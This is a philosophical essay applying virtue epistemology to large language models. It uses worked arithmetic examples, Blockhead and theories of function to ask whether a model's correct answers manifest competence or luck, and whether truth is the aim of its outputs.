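# Virtue epistemology and language models: whether correct answers are creditable to competence

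## Knowledge as success through ability

According to virtue epistemology, a family of theories in the philosophy of knowledge, a person knows something when they get it right because of their own intellectual ability, such as good eyesight, memory or reasoning, and not by luck. Philosophers developed these theories for human beings, but large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now also answer questions, often correctly. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", a model will produce "Paris". If virtue epistemology is right, the model knows that answer, rather than merely outputting it, only if the success comes from the model's own ability.

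The best-known versions of the theory are Ernest Sosa's, John Greco's and Duncan Pritchard's. Few papers apply any of the three directly to language models, so most applications are inferences from the theory, not positions these philosophers have published.

### Why true belief is not enough

Someone can name a capital city correctly by guessing, but a lucky guess isn't knowledge. Philosophers traditionally excluded such guesses by requiring justification, so that knowing something meant believing it, being right, and having good grounds. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a short paper with counterexamples to this definition, and philosophers now call similar cases Gettier cases.

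A clear Gettier case comes from Zagzebski (1994), in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*. Mary's eyesight is good enough for her to recognise her husband in his usual chair from fifteen feet away in dim light, and she has done so many times. One day she looks into the living room, sees a man in the chair and believes that her husband is sitting in the room. The man is her husband's brother, who looks a lot like him and who, as far as she knows, is in Australia. But her husband is in the room too, on the other side, where she cannot see him. Her belief is true, and she formed it as carefully as she usually forms such beliefs, yet she does not know that her husband is there. According to *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?*, virtually all epistemologists agree with that verdict. The Indian philosopher Sriharsa constructed similar examples in the 1100s, long before Gettier's paper.

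By bad luck, Mary's normally dependable eyesight misled her, but her belief happened to be true anyway. Zagzebski turns this into a recipe for counterexamples. It starts with a belief that has enough of whatever a theory adds to truth (justification, reliability, properly working faculties) for knowledge, but that is false through bad luck. It then adds a second, unrelated stroke of luck that makes the belief true. The recipe works against any theory on which the added ingredient is closely tied to truth but does not guarantee it. Zagzebski directed Mary's case against Alvin Plantinga, who held that a belief has the needed quality when it comes from faculties that work properly, in a suitable environment, according to a design plan aimed at truth.

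The recipe matters for machines because reliability, the obvious point in a language model's favour, does not settle whether a particular true answer is true for the reason that makes the model reliable. If a model names capitals correctly 98 times in 100, that record is evidence of something, but Mary is also usually right when she thinks she sees her husband in his chair.

### The archer

Virtue epistemologists respond that knowledge requires a connection between the ability and the truth of the belief, whereas earlier theories required only that both be present. Mary has good eyesight and a true belief, but her eyesight is not why she has the true belief. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology* (2021), Greco describes knowledge as success from virtue, as opposed to merely lucky success.

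Sosa's version is the most widely discussed. According to *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective*, a survey of his work, he first sketched the approach in the last few paragraphs of a 1980 paper. He proposed evaluating stable dispositions for forming beliefs first, with a belief getting its good standing from the disposition that produced it. In his 2007 book *A Virtue Epistemology*, he treated belief as a kind of performance and compared it to an archer's shot.

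A shot is *accurate* if it hits the target. It is *adroit* if it manifests the archer's skill, whether or not it hits. It is *apt* if it is accurate because it is adroit. A shot can be accurate and adroit without being apt. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Explanations* retells an example that recurs in Sosa's books, in which an archer shoots skilfully, an unexpected wind blows the arrow off course, and another wind blows it back. The arrow hits the target by luck, even though the archer shot well.

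Sosa calls this skill a competence. In 2007 he defined it as a disposition with a basis in the competent agent, one that in appropriately normal conditions would "ensure (or make highly likely) the success of any relevant performance issued by it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* gives the full definition. Because the basis has to lie in the performer, a disposition that exists only because somebody else stands by to correct the result would not count. Success has to be likely only in normal conditions, so a competent agent can still fail in unusual ones.

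Belief fits the scheme once we treat it as a performance that aims at truth. Sosa (2008), in *Knowing full well*, gives the three levels: a belief may be true, it may be competent, and it may be true because competent. Written out as a definition:

- S knows that p if and only if S believes that p, the belief is true, and it is true because it manifests an intellectual competence of S's.

A belief that meets these conditions is an *apt belief*. Sosa calls apt belief animal knowledge, to distinguish it from a more demanding kind in which the knower also aptly takes the belief to be apt. Mary's belief is accurate and adroit but not apt, so she lacks even animal knowledge. The model's answer "Paris" is accurate, but that does not establish that it is adroit, let alone apt.

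A performance can be apt even if the competence behind it is fallible or could easily have been lost. Greco notes that a good baseball hitter has the ability to hit even though he does not get a hit every time and would probably do badly in a war zone. An archer who narrowly escaped being drugged before the match might easily have missed, but on Sosa's view the shot she made was apt. Sosa (2010) says the same of perception in *Replies to My Critics*. He holds that a performance is "creditable to the performer" if it succeeds through the exercise of a competence in its proper conditions, however easily the competence or the conditions might have failed. So a model's mistakes on other questions are not enough to show that it does not know the capital of France.

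John Turri argues that knowledge does not require reliability, because no other achievement does. Studies of ordinary usage reviewed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy give him some support. For beliefs from perception and memory, people attributed knowledge about 80 percent of the time, whether the person in the story was right about such things 10 percent of the time or 90 percent. How people use the word "know" does not settle what knowledge is, though virtue epistemologists have usually claimed to be describing the ordinary concept. Even if Turri is right, a true belief must still come from the knower's ability, reliable or not, to count as knowledge.

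The account therefore depends almost entirely on what "because" means. Robert Roberts and Jay Wood object that the approach tells us little until someone explains what it means to believe the truth because of a virtue. Their objection is stronger for a language model than for a person with good eyesight, since we have long practice in judging whether someone saw something or was lucky, and almost none in making that judgment about neural networks.

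### Credit, and two kinds of virtue

Many virtue epistemologists accept the *credit thesis*, which holds that you know something only if you deserve credit for believing the truth about it, as an archer deserves credit for an apt shot. Wayne Riggs defends the thesis and calls knowledge "an achievement for which the knower deserves credit". He means only that the true belief is attributable to you as an agent, not that you deserve praise for it. Nobody praises a healthy adult for seeing that a cup is on the table, but the success is still attributable to them. Jennifer Lackey has argued that the thesis fails for much of what we learn from other people. Her objection bears on language models because they learn from other people's writing.

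Part of the appeal of the thesis is that it explains why knowledge is worth more than a mere true belief that is just as useful. Zagzebski illustrates the problem with a coffee machine. A good cup of coffee is no better because it came from a reliable machine, and she argues that a true belief is likewise no better because it came from a reliable process. She attributes the extra value to the knower's virtuous agency, while Sosa and Greco attribute it to achievement, meaning success through ability. The two answers seldom lead to different conclusions about human knowers, but they might for a language model, because it is easier to argue that a model has abilities than that it has the kind of agency Zagzebski has in mind.

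This difference reflects a standard division in the field. *Virtue reliabilists*, among them Sosa, Greco and Alvin Goldman, count faculties such as perception, memory and intuition as intellectual virtues. *Virtue responsibilists*, among them Zagzebski, Lorraine Code and James Montmarquet, mean cultivated character traits such as conscientiousness and open-mindedness, and typically expect good motives to go with them. Some philosophers think it is pointless to argue over which are the real virtues. Jason Baehr has argued that reliabilists need the traits as well, since a person sometimes reaches the truth through courage or perseverance and not just through good memory. If the division stands, it matters a great deal for machines, because an artefact might have a faculty, but a motive to find the truth, or a character formed over years of effort, is much harder to ascribe to one. This is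 an inference from the two theories, though a fairly direct one.

### How a language model produces an answer

To judge whether "Paris" came from an ability of the model's, we need to know roughly how the model produced it. A language model is a function that takes in a sequence of *tokens* (words, parts of words and punctuation marks) and estimates, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. In a large language model, a neural network computes this function. As Keeling and Street (2024) explain in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, the network first turns each token into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to tokens from similar contexts. It then passes these lists through a series of blocks, each of which refines the representation of how the tokens relate to one another, and converts the final result into probabilities.

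The network's computation depends on its parameters, hundreds of billions of numbers that are adjusted during training. In *pretraining*, the network predicts each token in an enormous amount of text, largely from the internet, using the tokens before it. The training procedure then calculates a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual next token. If that token is "Paris", a probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 2.3. An algorithm then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and the process repeats.

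The penalty measures how far the prediction is from the text, whether or not the text is true. If someone has written that Sydney is the capital of Australia, training on that passage pushes the network towards "Sydney". But a network cannot predict text about capitals well without something that at least works like information about capitals. Keeling and Street give "Paris is the capital of ___" as an example of general knowledge in the form of a next-token problem, along with examples from chemistry, programming and logic. One may call all of this *pattern completion*, meaning producing a continuation that resembles the training text, but that does not settle whether completing patterns this well amounts to a competence in geography.

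Developers usually train the model further after pretraining. In *fine-tuning on human ratings*, people score or compare the model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. Raters often prefer a true answer, but they may also prefer one that is confident or agreeable. In *reinforcement learning on checked answers*, the model makes many attempts at problems whose results a program can check, such as calculations with known answers or code with tests, and training strengthens the tendencies that led to passing attempts. This method rewards correct answers, or at least answers that pass the check.

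A trained model's parameters normally stay fixed when it answers a question, but its *prompt*, the text it receives, varies. The prompt includes the question, any earlier conversation, the developer's instructions and sometimes documents found by a search. A model that finds "Paris" in a document in its prompt differs from one that has only its parameters, much as a student with an open textbook differs from one without. The model may also write out intermediate steps before it answers, which improves its results in arithmetic and other reasoning.

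The program chooses each token of the answer by *sampling*, a random draw in which each token's chance of selection is its probability. Keeling and Street illustrate this with the question "Who directed Fight Club?" The draw may pick "David"; the program then adds that token to the text and runs the model again, and the next draw may pick "Fincher". Because each token is drawn at random, the same question can get different answers on different occasions. This hardly matters for the capital of France, because nearly all of the probability falls on "Paris". For a more obscure capital, the probability may be spread over several cities, and a correct answer then looks a good deal like a guess.

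### Whether there is a belief to assess

Sosa, like most virtue epistemologists, treats knowledge as a kind of belief, so a language model without beliefs would know nothing, however good its output. Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs. Keeling and Street examine the related question of whether models have *credences*, which are degrees of confidence in a proposition. They find it at least plausible that models do but consider the evidence inconclusive. They also doubt the methods researchers use to measure credences, which might fail to track a model's credences even if it has some. One method is to ask the model how confident it is. Another is to ask the same question many times and infer confidence from how often the model repeats an answer, so that 95 matching answers in 100 trials suggest a confidence of about 95 percent. A third is to present a claim as a true-or-false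 question and use the probability the model assigns to "True".

We can ask about aptness without first settling that argument if we suppose that something in the model plays the part of a belief. This could be an internal state that links France with Paris and guides the model's output, or an answer that the model gives consistently across repeated samples and different wordings. Sosa's notion of belief is broad enough to make the supposition less strained than it sounds. In an interview with Marshall (2016), *The Virtue Epistemologists*, he distinguishes judgments, in which we intentionally try to get a question right, from functional beliefs, which can aim at accuracy without anyone intending it. In his 2015 book *Judgment and Agency*, functional beliefs include the implicit representations of our surroundings that guide everyday behaviour. A model's stored information about capitals looks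 more like a functional belief than a judgment, though this comparison is an inference and not Sosa's claim.

If the supposition is false, language models have no knowledge in Sosa's sense. Their outputs might still be apt, because he applies the three assessments to any performance with an aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a heartbeat as an example of a performance that has an aim but no intention.

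If we grant the supposition, we can ask whether a model that answers "Paris" has a competence in the subject, and whether this answer manifests it. Apt performances have aims, so we can also ask whether a system without intentions can have an aim, and whether something that may not be an agent can deserve credit for a success. How far the model's own ability explains its correct answers is partly an empirical question, which experiments inside the network and tests with unfamiliar problems can help answer. The people who wrote the training text also have a claim to some of the credit, and even a competent model can be right by luck. Besides apt answers, some accounts require a knower that can tell when its ability is likely to succeed, or one with a stable intellectual character, which is hard to find in a system that takes on a different character when prompted to.

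## What counts as a competence, and when an answer manifests one

Under Sosa's 2007 definition, a competence makes success likely in normal conditions. In *Judgment and Agency*, he spells out what those conditions involve and divides a complete competence into a seat, a shape and a situation.

### Seat, shape and situation

In *Manifesting One's Competences Successfully and Aptly*, Buhr, Jansen and Kiesling explain the analysis with the example of an archer. The *seat* is the lasting basis of his skill, the structures that years of practice have left in his brain, nervous system and body. His *shape* is his current condition. If he is drunk, he may miss every time even though those structures are intact. The *situation* is whatever matters outside him, such as a heavy wind. Sosa's own examples in *The Virtue Epistemologists* are distance and light for situation, and being tired or alert for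 shape.

Buhr and colleagues prefer to keep shape separate from skill, rather than say that the drunk archer has lost his skill for the evening. Their reason is that he only has to sober up to get his aim back, whereas it took him years to acquire it. The same test works for a language model, though this is an inference from Sosa's theory. Whatever a new prompt can restore in seconds belongs to the model's shape, and whatever only more training could supply belongs to its seat.

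On that test, the seat of a model's competence is its parameters, or weights, together with its tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, note that GPT-3 receives "940" as one token but "941" as two, "9" and "41". They think this quirk explains much of the trouble language models have had with longer sums.

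Shape covers the prompt and the sampling settings. The best-known setting is *temperature*, a number that the program divides the model's scores by before turning them into probabilities. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives "95" a probability of 0.9 and "105" a probability of 0.1. Changing the temperature to T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At temperature 2 this means taking square roots, which gives 0.75 and 0.25. At temperature 0.5 it means squaring, which raises "95" to about 0.99. The weights are the same in all three cases, so although the model fails more often at temperature 2, it keeps its competence in arithmetic, as an archer with shaking hands still has the skill of aiming.

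The effect of a prompt is harder to calculate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists prompt format, context length and output limits among the factors that affect a model's performance. A base model, which has had only pretraining, may be unable to answer in the form a test requires but still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests that, if the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models at all, competence lies in the probabilities a model assigns to strings of text, and performance in what it does when prompted. But those probabilities also depend on the preceding text, so they show how the seat, the model's weights, behaves in one particular shape, rather than the seat by itself.

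The same paper notes that worked examples in the prompt, or room to write out intermediate steps, can correct a model's errors. Both could count as getting the model into shape. But if the examples teach the model a rule that its weights did not already contain, part of the basis of the success lies in the prompt, supplied by whoever wrote it.

A language model's surroundings consist of text, so its situation is mostly the kind of question it receives. Two-digit sums and twelve-digit sums are different situations for a model, as targets at fifty metres and five hundred metres are for an archer. A question in a language that is rare in the training text puts the model in a worse situation, somewhat as poor light does the archer.

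Cognitive scientists draw a related distinction between competence and performance, which implies that a single test result proves little. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the example of two students, one who succeeds without competence by cheating and one who knows the material but fails because of anxiety. According to the paper, researchers who study language models almost always use the distinction to discount successes rather than to excuse failures. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites Harding and Sharadin's definition, on which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". This is very close to Sosa's notion of competence, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes as a disposition to succeed reliably enough when one tries. Both definitions leave open what trying could be for a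 system that may have no intentions.

### Causing a success and manifesting a competence

A model's true answer is apt only if the model's competence produces that success in the right way. This can fail to happen even when the model has the competence and is in good shape and a suitable situation. Suppose a wizard who hates fragile things is watching a wine glass. When someone strikes it, he zaps it to pieces before the blow can crack it. The glass breaks because it is fragile, since the wizard would have left a sturdy one alone. But its breaking would have manifested its fragility only if the blow had cracked it.

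Sosa therefore requires a success to manifest the competence, not just result from it. In a passage that Buhr and colleagues quote, he warns that a success may derive from competence "deviantly, by luck". In *Mind-World Relations* (2015) he uses the same idea to explain perception and intentional action as well as knowledge. Turri's solution to the Gettier problem in *Manifest Failure* uses a similar general distinction between an outcome that manifests a disposition and one that merely happens because of it.

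The same problem can arise in a machine, without any wizards. Imagine a calculator that works out 36 + 59 correctly, but carrying the digit overheats a worn memory chip. The chip loses the result, and the random digits left in its place happen to be 9 and 5. The calculator's competence helps cause the correct output, because the chip would not have overheated without the calculation, but the output is still correct by luck.

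Greco reads "because" differently. On his account, you know something when your ability is salient in the explanation of why you believe the truth, meaning it stands out among the causes. Investigators blame a fire on a spark and don't mention the oxygen, though the fire needed both. In the wizard case the wizard stands out, not the fragility, so Greco and Sosa can agree about it.

But what stands out depends partly on what people find surprising and what they want to know. An engineer comparing two calculators will explain a right answer by the circuits. Someone amazed that a chatbot can name an obscure capital may explain it by the huge amount of text used in training. If salience were all that mattered, the same answer could count as knowledge in the engineer's conversation but not in the other. (A related problem arises when people learn from each other, since the speaker's ability may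 stand out more than the hearer's.) Manifestation does not vary with the audience, so it is the better notion for judging a machine. However, philosophers have no agreed formula for when an outcome manifests a disposition, and must rely on judgment about cases.

### Three ways to reach 95

Three imaginary systems all answer 95 when asked for 36 + 59. The 90 two-digit numbers, from 10 to 99, form 8,100 ordered pairs. The sums of these pairs run from 20 to 198, so there are 179 possible answers.

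The *memoriser* has a table of 810 pairs with their sums. For any other pair it picks one of the 179 possible sums at random. Over the whole range, its expected number of right answers is

810 + (7,290 × 1/179) ≈ 850.7

which is an accuracy of about 10.5 percent. About 41 of those right answers are lucky guesses. If 36 + 59 is in the table, the answer 95 manifests a competence to recall stored sums. If it isn't, the system just got lucky.

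Sosa might grant the lucky guess a little more than that. Buhr and colleagues discuss his example of a swimmer lost at sea, who picks one of 360 directions arbitrarily, swims straight and reaches land. Sosa thinks the guess is minimally competent, because the swimmer at least does not go round in circles, and that the success is apt to some extent. Similarly, the memoriser's guess is at least a possible sum. But Buhr and colleagues find Sosa's verdict puzzling, since he introduced aptness to exclude luck. The memoriser's case supports them, because whatever competence there is in avoiding impossible sums explains why the answer falls between 20 and 198, but not why it is 95.

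The *estimator* combines two partial rules, both assumed here to make the arithmetic easy. One rule gives the last digit of the sum and is always right. The other rounds each number to the nearest ten, with 5 rounding up, and adds them to get a rough total. The estimator then outputs the number closest to the rough total that has the right last digit, taking the lower one if two are equally close. For 42 + 31, the last digit is 3 and the rough total is 70, so it correctly outputs 73. For 34 + 23, the last digit is 7 and the rough total is 50, so it outputs 47 when it should output 57. Whether it succeeds depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. It succeeds for 75 of the 100 combinations of last digits, so it is right for 75 percent of pairs, or 6,075 out of 8,100.

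The *column adder* uses the method that schools teach. It adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. It gets all 8,100 pairs right, and its answer of 95 manifests a competence to add.

The estimator is the hard case. The 5 in its answer, 95, manifests a perfect competence with last digits. The 9 is less creditable to competence. The rough total for 36 + 59 is 100, midway between 95 and 105, the two nearest numbers ending in 5, and the estimator is right only because it takes the lower number in a tie. For 35 + 59, the rough total is still 100 but the last digit is 4, so the estimator outputs 104, which is closer to 100 than the right answer, 94.

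*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a real shortcut of this kind. BERT, an older language model, had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, and one of its heuristics was that a sentence entails any sentence made from its words. By that rule, "the dog chased the cat" would entail "the cat chased the dog". The paper argues that such heuristics do not explain *modally robust* performance, meaning success that would have continued if the details had been somewhat different. The estimator's success on 36 + 59 isn't robust. It is fair to say that its answer of 95 manifests a competence to approximate sums, but not a competence to add.

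We cannot tell from a single answer which system produced it, and a full test may not be enough either, because a memoriser with all 8,100 sums in its table would match the column adder on every pair. Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) offers a way to tell them apart, adapted from the philosopher Martin Davies's account of *tacit knowledge*. A system conforms to a rule if its outputs match the rule, but it has tacit knowledge of the rule only if a single internal mechanism, a *causal common factor*, produces all the outputs that fit the pattern. A memoriser has a separate process for each input.

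The test is to interfere with the mechanism. If we disable the carry from the ones column in the column adder, it will go wrong on all 3,645 pairs that need that carry, including 36 + 59, for which it will output 85. If we change the entry for 36 + 59 in the complete table, only that answer changes. Budding sets aside whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in any stronger sense, and she does not discuss aptness. But her test gives virtue epistemologists evidence they need about which competence normally produces a machine's answer. It would still miss a one-off accident like the overheated chip.

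### Whether an ability has to be reliable

According to Buhr and colleagues, Sosa holds that competences can be more or less reliable, but that a disposition with very low reliability falls below the threshold for being a competence. This conflicts with Turri's claim that achievements do not require reliability. His claim is plausible for achievements in general. A beginner at archery may hit the target only once in twenty shots, but that hit may be due to her good aim. A child's first steps are an achievement even if most attempts end in a fall.

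Suppose the estimator had a much worse rounding rule and got only 20 percent of sums right. Sosa might say it fell below the threshold for competence. On Turri's view, its right answers could still come from ability if the rules explained them. The rules probably would, since guessing among 179 sums succeeds only about 0.56 percent of the time. Turri seems right that a poor average does not by itself disqualify the successes. But his view does not credit the memoriser's correct guesses to ability, because no ability, however poor, explains why they are correct.

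The memoriser's 10.5 percent is an average of perfect ability over a tenth of the range and no ability over the rest, so it is not really a case of unreliable ability. To describe any system's reliability, we have to decide which problems to average over.

### How widely to draw a competence

This leads to an objection to the whole approach. The memoriser is 10.5 percent reliable at adding two-digit numbers, but 100 percent reliable at adding the 810 pairs in its table. The estimator is 75 percent reliable over all pairs, 60 percent over the pairs that produce a tie, and 100 percent on 36 + 59, since it always gives the same right answer. If we can define competences as broadly or narrowly as we like, we can find a competence behind any success, or deny that there is one. Critics of reliabilism call this the *generality problem*.

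*Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective* explains that there are potentially infinitely many combinations of seat, shape and situation, so Sosa needed to say which of them deserve the name "competence". In 2010 he answered that this depends partly on the conditions in which a society values good performance. We judge people's eyesight by how well they see when they are sober and alert and the light is good, because we care about those conditions. We could also define a disposition to see well while drunk at dusk, but we have little use for one.

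People also have a use for the ability to add whatever numbers come up in a bill or a measurement. On Sosa's view, the ability to add 810 arbitrary pairs is not a competence, because nobody has a use for it. This does not rule out all memorized knowledge, since schools value knowing the multiplication table up to twelve times twelve, which is a list of 144 products.

One worry about Sosa's answer is that what a society values can change, and it seems odd that a calculator could gain or lose a competence without itself changing. Sosa can reply that only the name changes and the disposition stays the same. A worry more specific to language models is that people have had far less time to settle what counts as a fair prompt than what counts as good light. If a model adds correctly only when prompted to write out every step, it isn't obvious whether it is in poor shape without that instruction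 or lacks part of the competence.

Zagzebski's theory suggests a stricter answer, though applying it here is an inference. *Defining Knowledge* (2024), a paper about language models, summarises her view that an act of intellectual virtue imitates the behaviour of virtuous people and succeeds for that reason, not by accident. On this view, the relevant dispositions are those of a person who cares about the truth, which include care in calculation but not being right about 810 arbitrary pairs. But Zagzebski takes the virtues to be properties of persons, so her answer excludes both the memoriser and the column adder, along with every other machine that is not a person.

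Budding's causal common factors offer a better supplement to Sosa. What people value can determine that the subject is addition, and the mechanism then determines how much of that subject a system's competence covers. The column adder uses one mechanism for every pair. The estimator also applies its rules to every pair, so 75 percent is the fair measure of its reliability at addition, and we may not make it look perfect by picking out the single pair 36 and 59. The memoriser looks up entries or guesses, and neither is a way of adding. Some choice remains, since a mechanism can have parts that we could count separately, but there is much less room to describe a lucky system as competent.

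### Blockhead and the competence to recall

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine now called Blockhead. As Millière and Buckner describe it, Blockhead's conversation is indistinguishable from an adult human's, but it looks up its replies. A large and clever team has spent a very long time writing the best response to anything a questioner might ask. Philosophers generally agree that Blockhead would not be intelligent, because intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour and not just on the behaviour.

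Millière and Buckner take seriously the possibility that language models are like Blockheads. They cite research in which neural networks memorised millions of randomly assigned labels, which followed no rule that the networks could have learned. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably learned from trillions of tokens of text, and some of its answers could be copies or near copies of that text. Millière and Buckner treat copying as the explanation that evidence has to refute. They conclude that language models are more than Blockheads, because the models can also flexibly blend patterns from their training text to produce something new.

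But even if a model were a Blockhead, its answers wouldn't have to be lucky. Blockhead outputs 95 because its table contains 95, and it will do the same tomorrow. Virtue reliabilists count memory as an intellectual virtue. Most adults who say seven eights are fifty-six recall it without working it out, and nobody thinks they are guessing. If a system dependably stores and retrieves answers, and the basis for this lies in the system, then its recall meets Sosa's definition of a competence, and an answer can manifest it.

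The fact that Blockhead's programmers did all the work doesn't show that Blockhead lacks a competence to recall, because Sosa's definition concerns where a disposition has its basis, not where it came from. It does matter for how to divide the credit, since a person's memory usually preserves something the person once learned or worked out.

So the charges "the answer was lucky" and "the system was only completing a pattern" can each be true without the other. When the memoriser looks up 36 + 59 in its table, it completes a stored pattern, but not by luck. If it misreads the problem as 35 + 60, it still outputs 95, but is now right by luck. The calculator with the overheated chip was also right by luck, although it calculated its answer. An answer is lucky if no competence explains why it is true, whereas pattern completion is a process that might or might not be a competence in the subject.

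The charge of pattern completion is more damaging for some subjects than for others. Even a geographer recalls the capital of France rather than calculating it, so a model that recalls it dependably, however we word the question, may have all the competence the question calls for. The varied wording matters because, by Budding's test, a network that stored every sentence about Paris separately would lack a common mechanism that would make its answers depend on one piece of information. Addition is different because its rule applies to numbers that nobody has written down together. A memoriser with all 8,100 sums in its table can recall 36 + 59 aptly, but it can't work out 136 + 59.

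## Whether a system without intentions can perform aptly

When the column adder outputs 95 for 36 + 59, we call it a success because we assume that the adder is supposed to output the sum. An output that has no aim cannot hit or miss. An archer has an aim because she intends to hit the target, but a calculator intends nothing, and many people would say the same of a language model. There is still a case that a model without intentions can perform aptly:

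1. Any performance with an aim can be apt, whether or not anyone intends it.
2. A thing can have an aim because it has a function, as a heart does.
3. Selection can give a thing a function.
4. Training is a form of selection.
5. So a trained model's answers can have an aim, and they are apt when they achieve it through the model's competence.

This argument is an inference from Sosa's theory, combined with a theory of function from the philosophy of biology. It is not Sosa's own.

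### Aims that nobody intends

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a heartbeat as an example of an unintentional performance. A heartbeat is accurate if blood moves around the body, adroit if it manifests the heart's disposition to pump, and apt if the blood moves because the heart pumped it. If a patient's heart beats feebly during an operation while a machine circulates the blood, the heartbeats are accurate but not apt.

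Sosa's more recent vocabulary fits hearts less well. In *Epistemic Explanations* (2021) he describes his subject as the normativity of "attempts as attempts", and hearts do not attempt anything in the ordinary sense. If only real attempts can be apt, the argument fails at its first step. But *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective* treats this change as mostly terminological. Sosa also holds that some of our beliefs aim at accuracy simply because that is their function, so he seems to allow for aims that nobody consciously adopted.

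If having a function is enough to have an aim, aptness is fairly common. A thermometer that reads 20 degrees because its mercury has expanded to the right height performs aptly. It still doesn't know the temperature, because knowledge for Sosa is apt *belief* and a thermometer has no beliefs. Likewise, the argument could show that language models perform aptly without showing that they know anything.

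### How training could supply an aim

On the *etiological* account of function, a thing's function is the effect for which selection favoured it. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, which doctors find useful. But animals have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, so pumping is the function and the noise is a side effect. The account also explains how things can malfunction, because a heart too diseased to pump still has the function of pumping.

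Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, a book-length defence of the view that language models have minds, quote a definition of this kind from the philosopher Karen Neander. She defines an organ's proper function as whatever organs of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes, and that led natural selection to favour the genes for the organ. Cappelen and Dever accept that this definition excludes language models, which have no ancestors or genes. They propose a broader notion of aim that covers a system's development as well as its evolution. They describe training as a process in which each set of weights is scored on the training data, and the better the score, the more the next set inherits from it. They think it would be arbitrary to let feedback from evolution create aims but not feedback from training.

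Their description makes training sound more like evolution than it is. Natural selection works on a population whose members differ, and some leave more offspring than others. Pretraining uses *gradient descent*, an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts a single network's weights rather than selecting the best of several rival sets.

If selection requires competition between variants, gradient descent isn't selection. But a feature arguably needs only to exist because of its effects to have a function, and gradient descent meets that condition. The parameters have their values because shifts towards those values lowered the penalty. The looser condition also seems right for people. A pianist's fingering habits have functions, and she acquired them through practice and correction, without competition between pianists. Reinforcement learning comes closer to the stricter condition, because the model's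 different attempts at a problem compete.

A stranger consequence of the etiological account is that aims depend on history. If a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained model, the two networks would have the same dispositions with the same basis, so by Sosa's definition they would seem to have the same competences. Yet only the trained network would have an aim, so only its answers could be apt. Someone who finds this unacceptable will want a different theory of function. The case doesn't affect the models people actually use, all of which were trained.

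Aims can also come from design. An orange juicer is for extracting juice because its designer intended it to be. Cappelen and Dever doubt that design can make truth the aim of a language model. Programmers write the code that sets up the network, but training sets the weights, using more text than anyone could survey. The people who made the resulting model largely can't understand it.

This doubt seems too strong, because people often give functions to things whose workings they neither control nor understand. Farmers bred dogs to herd sheep long before anyone knew about genes. If developers train a model to answer questions correctly, and discard versions that do it badly, then answering correctly is plausibly one of its functions. Developers do have such purposes. The philosopher Lisa Miracchi Titus (2024) reports in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?* that OpenAI told the people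 who rated answers for InstructGPT, a model it trained in much the same way as ChatGPT, to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. A model can have this function and still perform it badly, just as a juicer can be too blunt to juice well.

### Likely text, approval, correct results and truth

Even if training and design give a model's answers an aim, the aim might not be truth. It could be to produce likely text, to please raters, or to pass a check. Answering "Paris" when asked for the capital of France probably achieves all of these, so it doesn't show which one is the aim. A question on which many people hold a false belief is a better test, because the true answer may differ from the one that is likely or pleasing.

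Many people believe that swallowed chewing gum stays in the stomach for seven years. In fact it normally passes through within days. Suppose that, in the training text, 70 percent of sentences beginning "If you swallow chewing gum, it will" continue with the myth and 30 percent continue with the truth. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat each continuation as a single token. A network that gives the myth a probability of 0.7 and the truth 0.3 has an average penalty of

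−(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3) ≈ 0.61

A network that gives the truth a probability of 0.99 and the myth 0.01 does much worse:

−(0.7 × ln 0.01 + 0.3 × ln 0.99) ≈ 3.23

Pretraining therefore pushes the network towards the proportions in the text. If the network then outputs the myth, it has produced the most common continuation through its competence at predicting text. That output is apt if the aim is likely text, but if the aim is truth, it is inaccurate, so it can't be apt. Sampling will sometimes pick the true continuation instead, but the truth of that output is luck, because the network's competence is in matching what people write.

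Ratings help only as far as the raters are well informed. Raters who believe the gum story will prefer answers that repeat it, unless they look it up. Their rankings also shape ChatGPT only indirectly. OpenAI used them to train a *reward model*, which predicts how people would rank an answer, and then trained ChatGPT to score well with it.

Cappelen and Dever argue that even training on text can make truth a network's aim. Because most of the people who wrote the text were trying to say something true, the text is largely true, and so is the output of a network trained on it. They suggest that children pick up the practice of telling the truth in a similar way, from the speech around them.

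The people who wrote that swallowed gum stays in the stomach for seven years were trying to say something true, but training still rewarded the network for matching their words. Philosophers of biology have a similar puzzle about frogs. A frog's tongue shoots out at flies, but also at other small dark moving things, so it isn't obvious which of these the strike aims at. One argument for flies is that only they fed the frog's ancestors. In pretraining, the counterpart of food is a lower penalty, which the network gets by matching the text, whether or not the text is true. On the etiological account, then, a purely pretrained network's output aims at likely text, and is often true as a side effect. Cappelen and Dever quote the philosopher Emma Borg as holding a similar view, that the norm for language models' outputs is "plausibility not truth". They reply that people also make things up and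 reason badly, yet still aim at truth. This shows that a model could aim at truth despite producing falsehoods, but not that it does.

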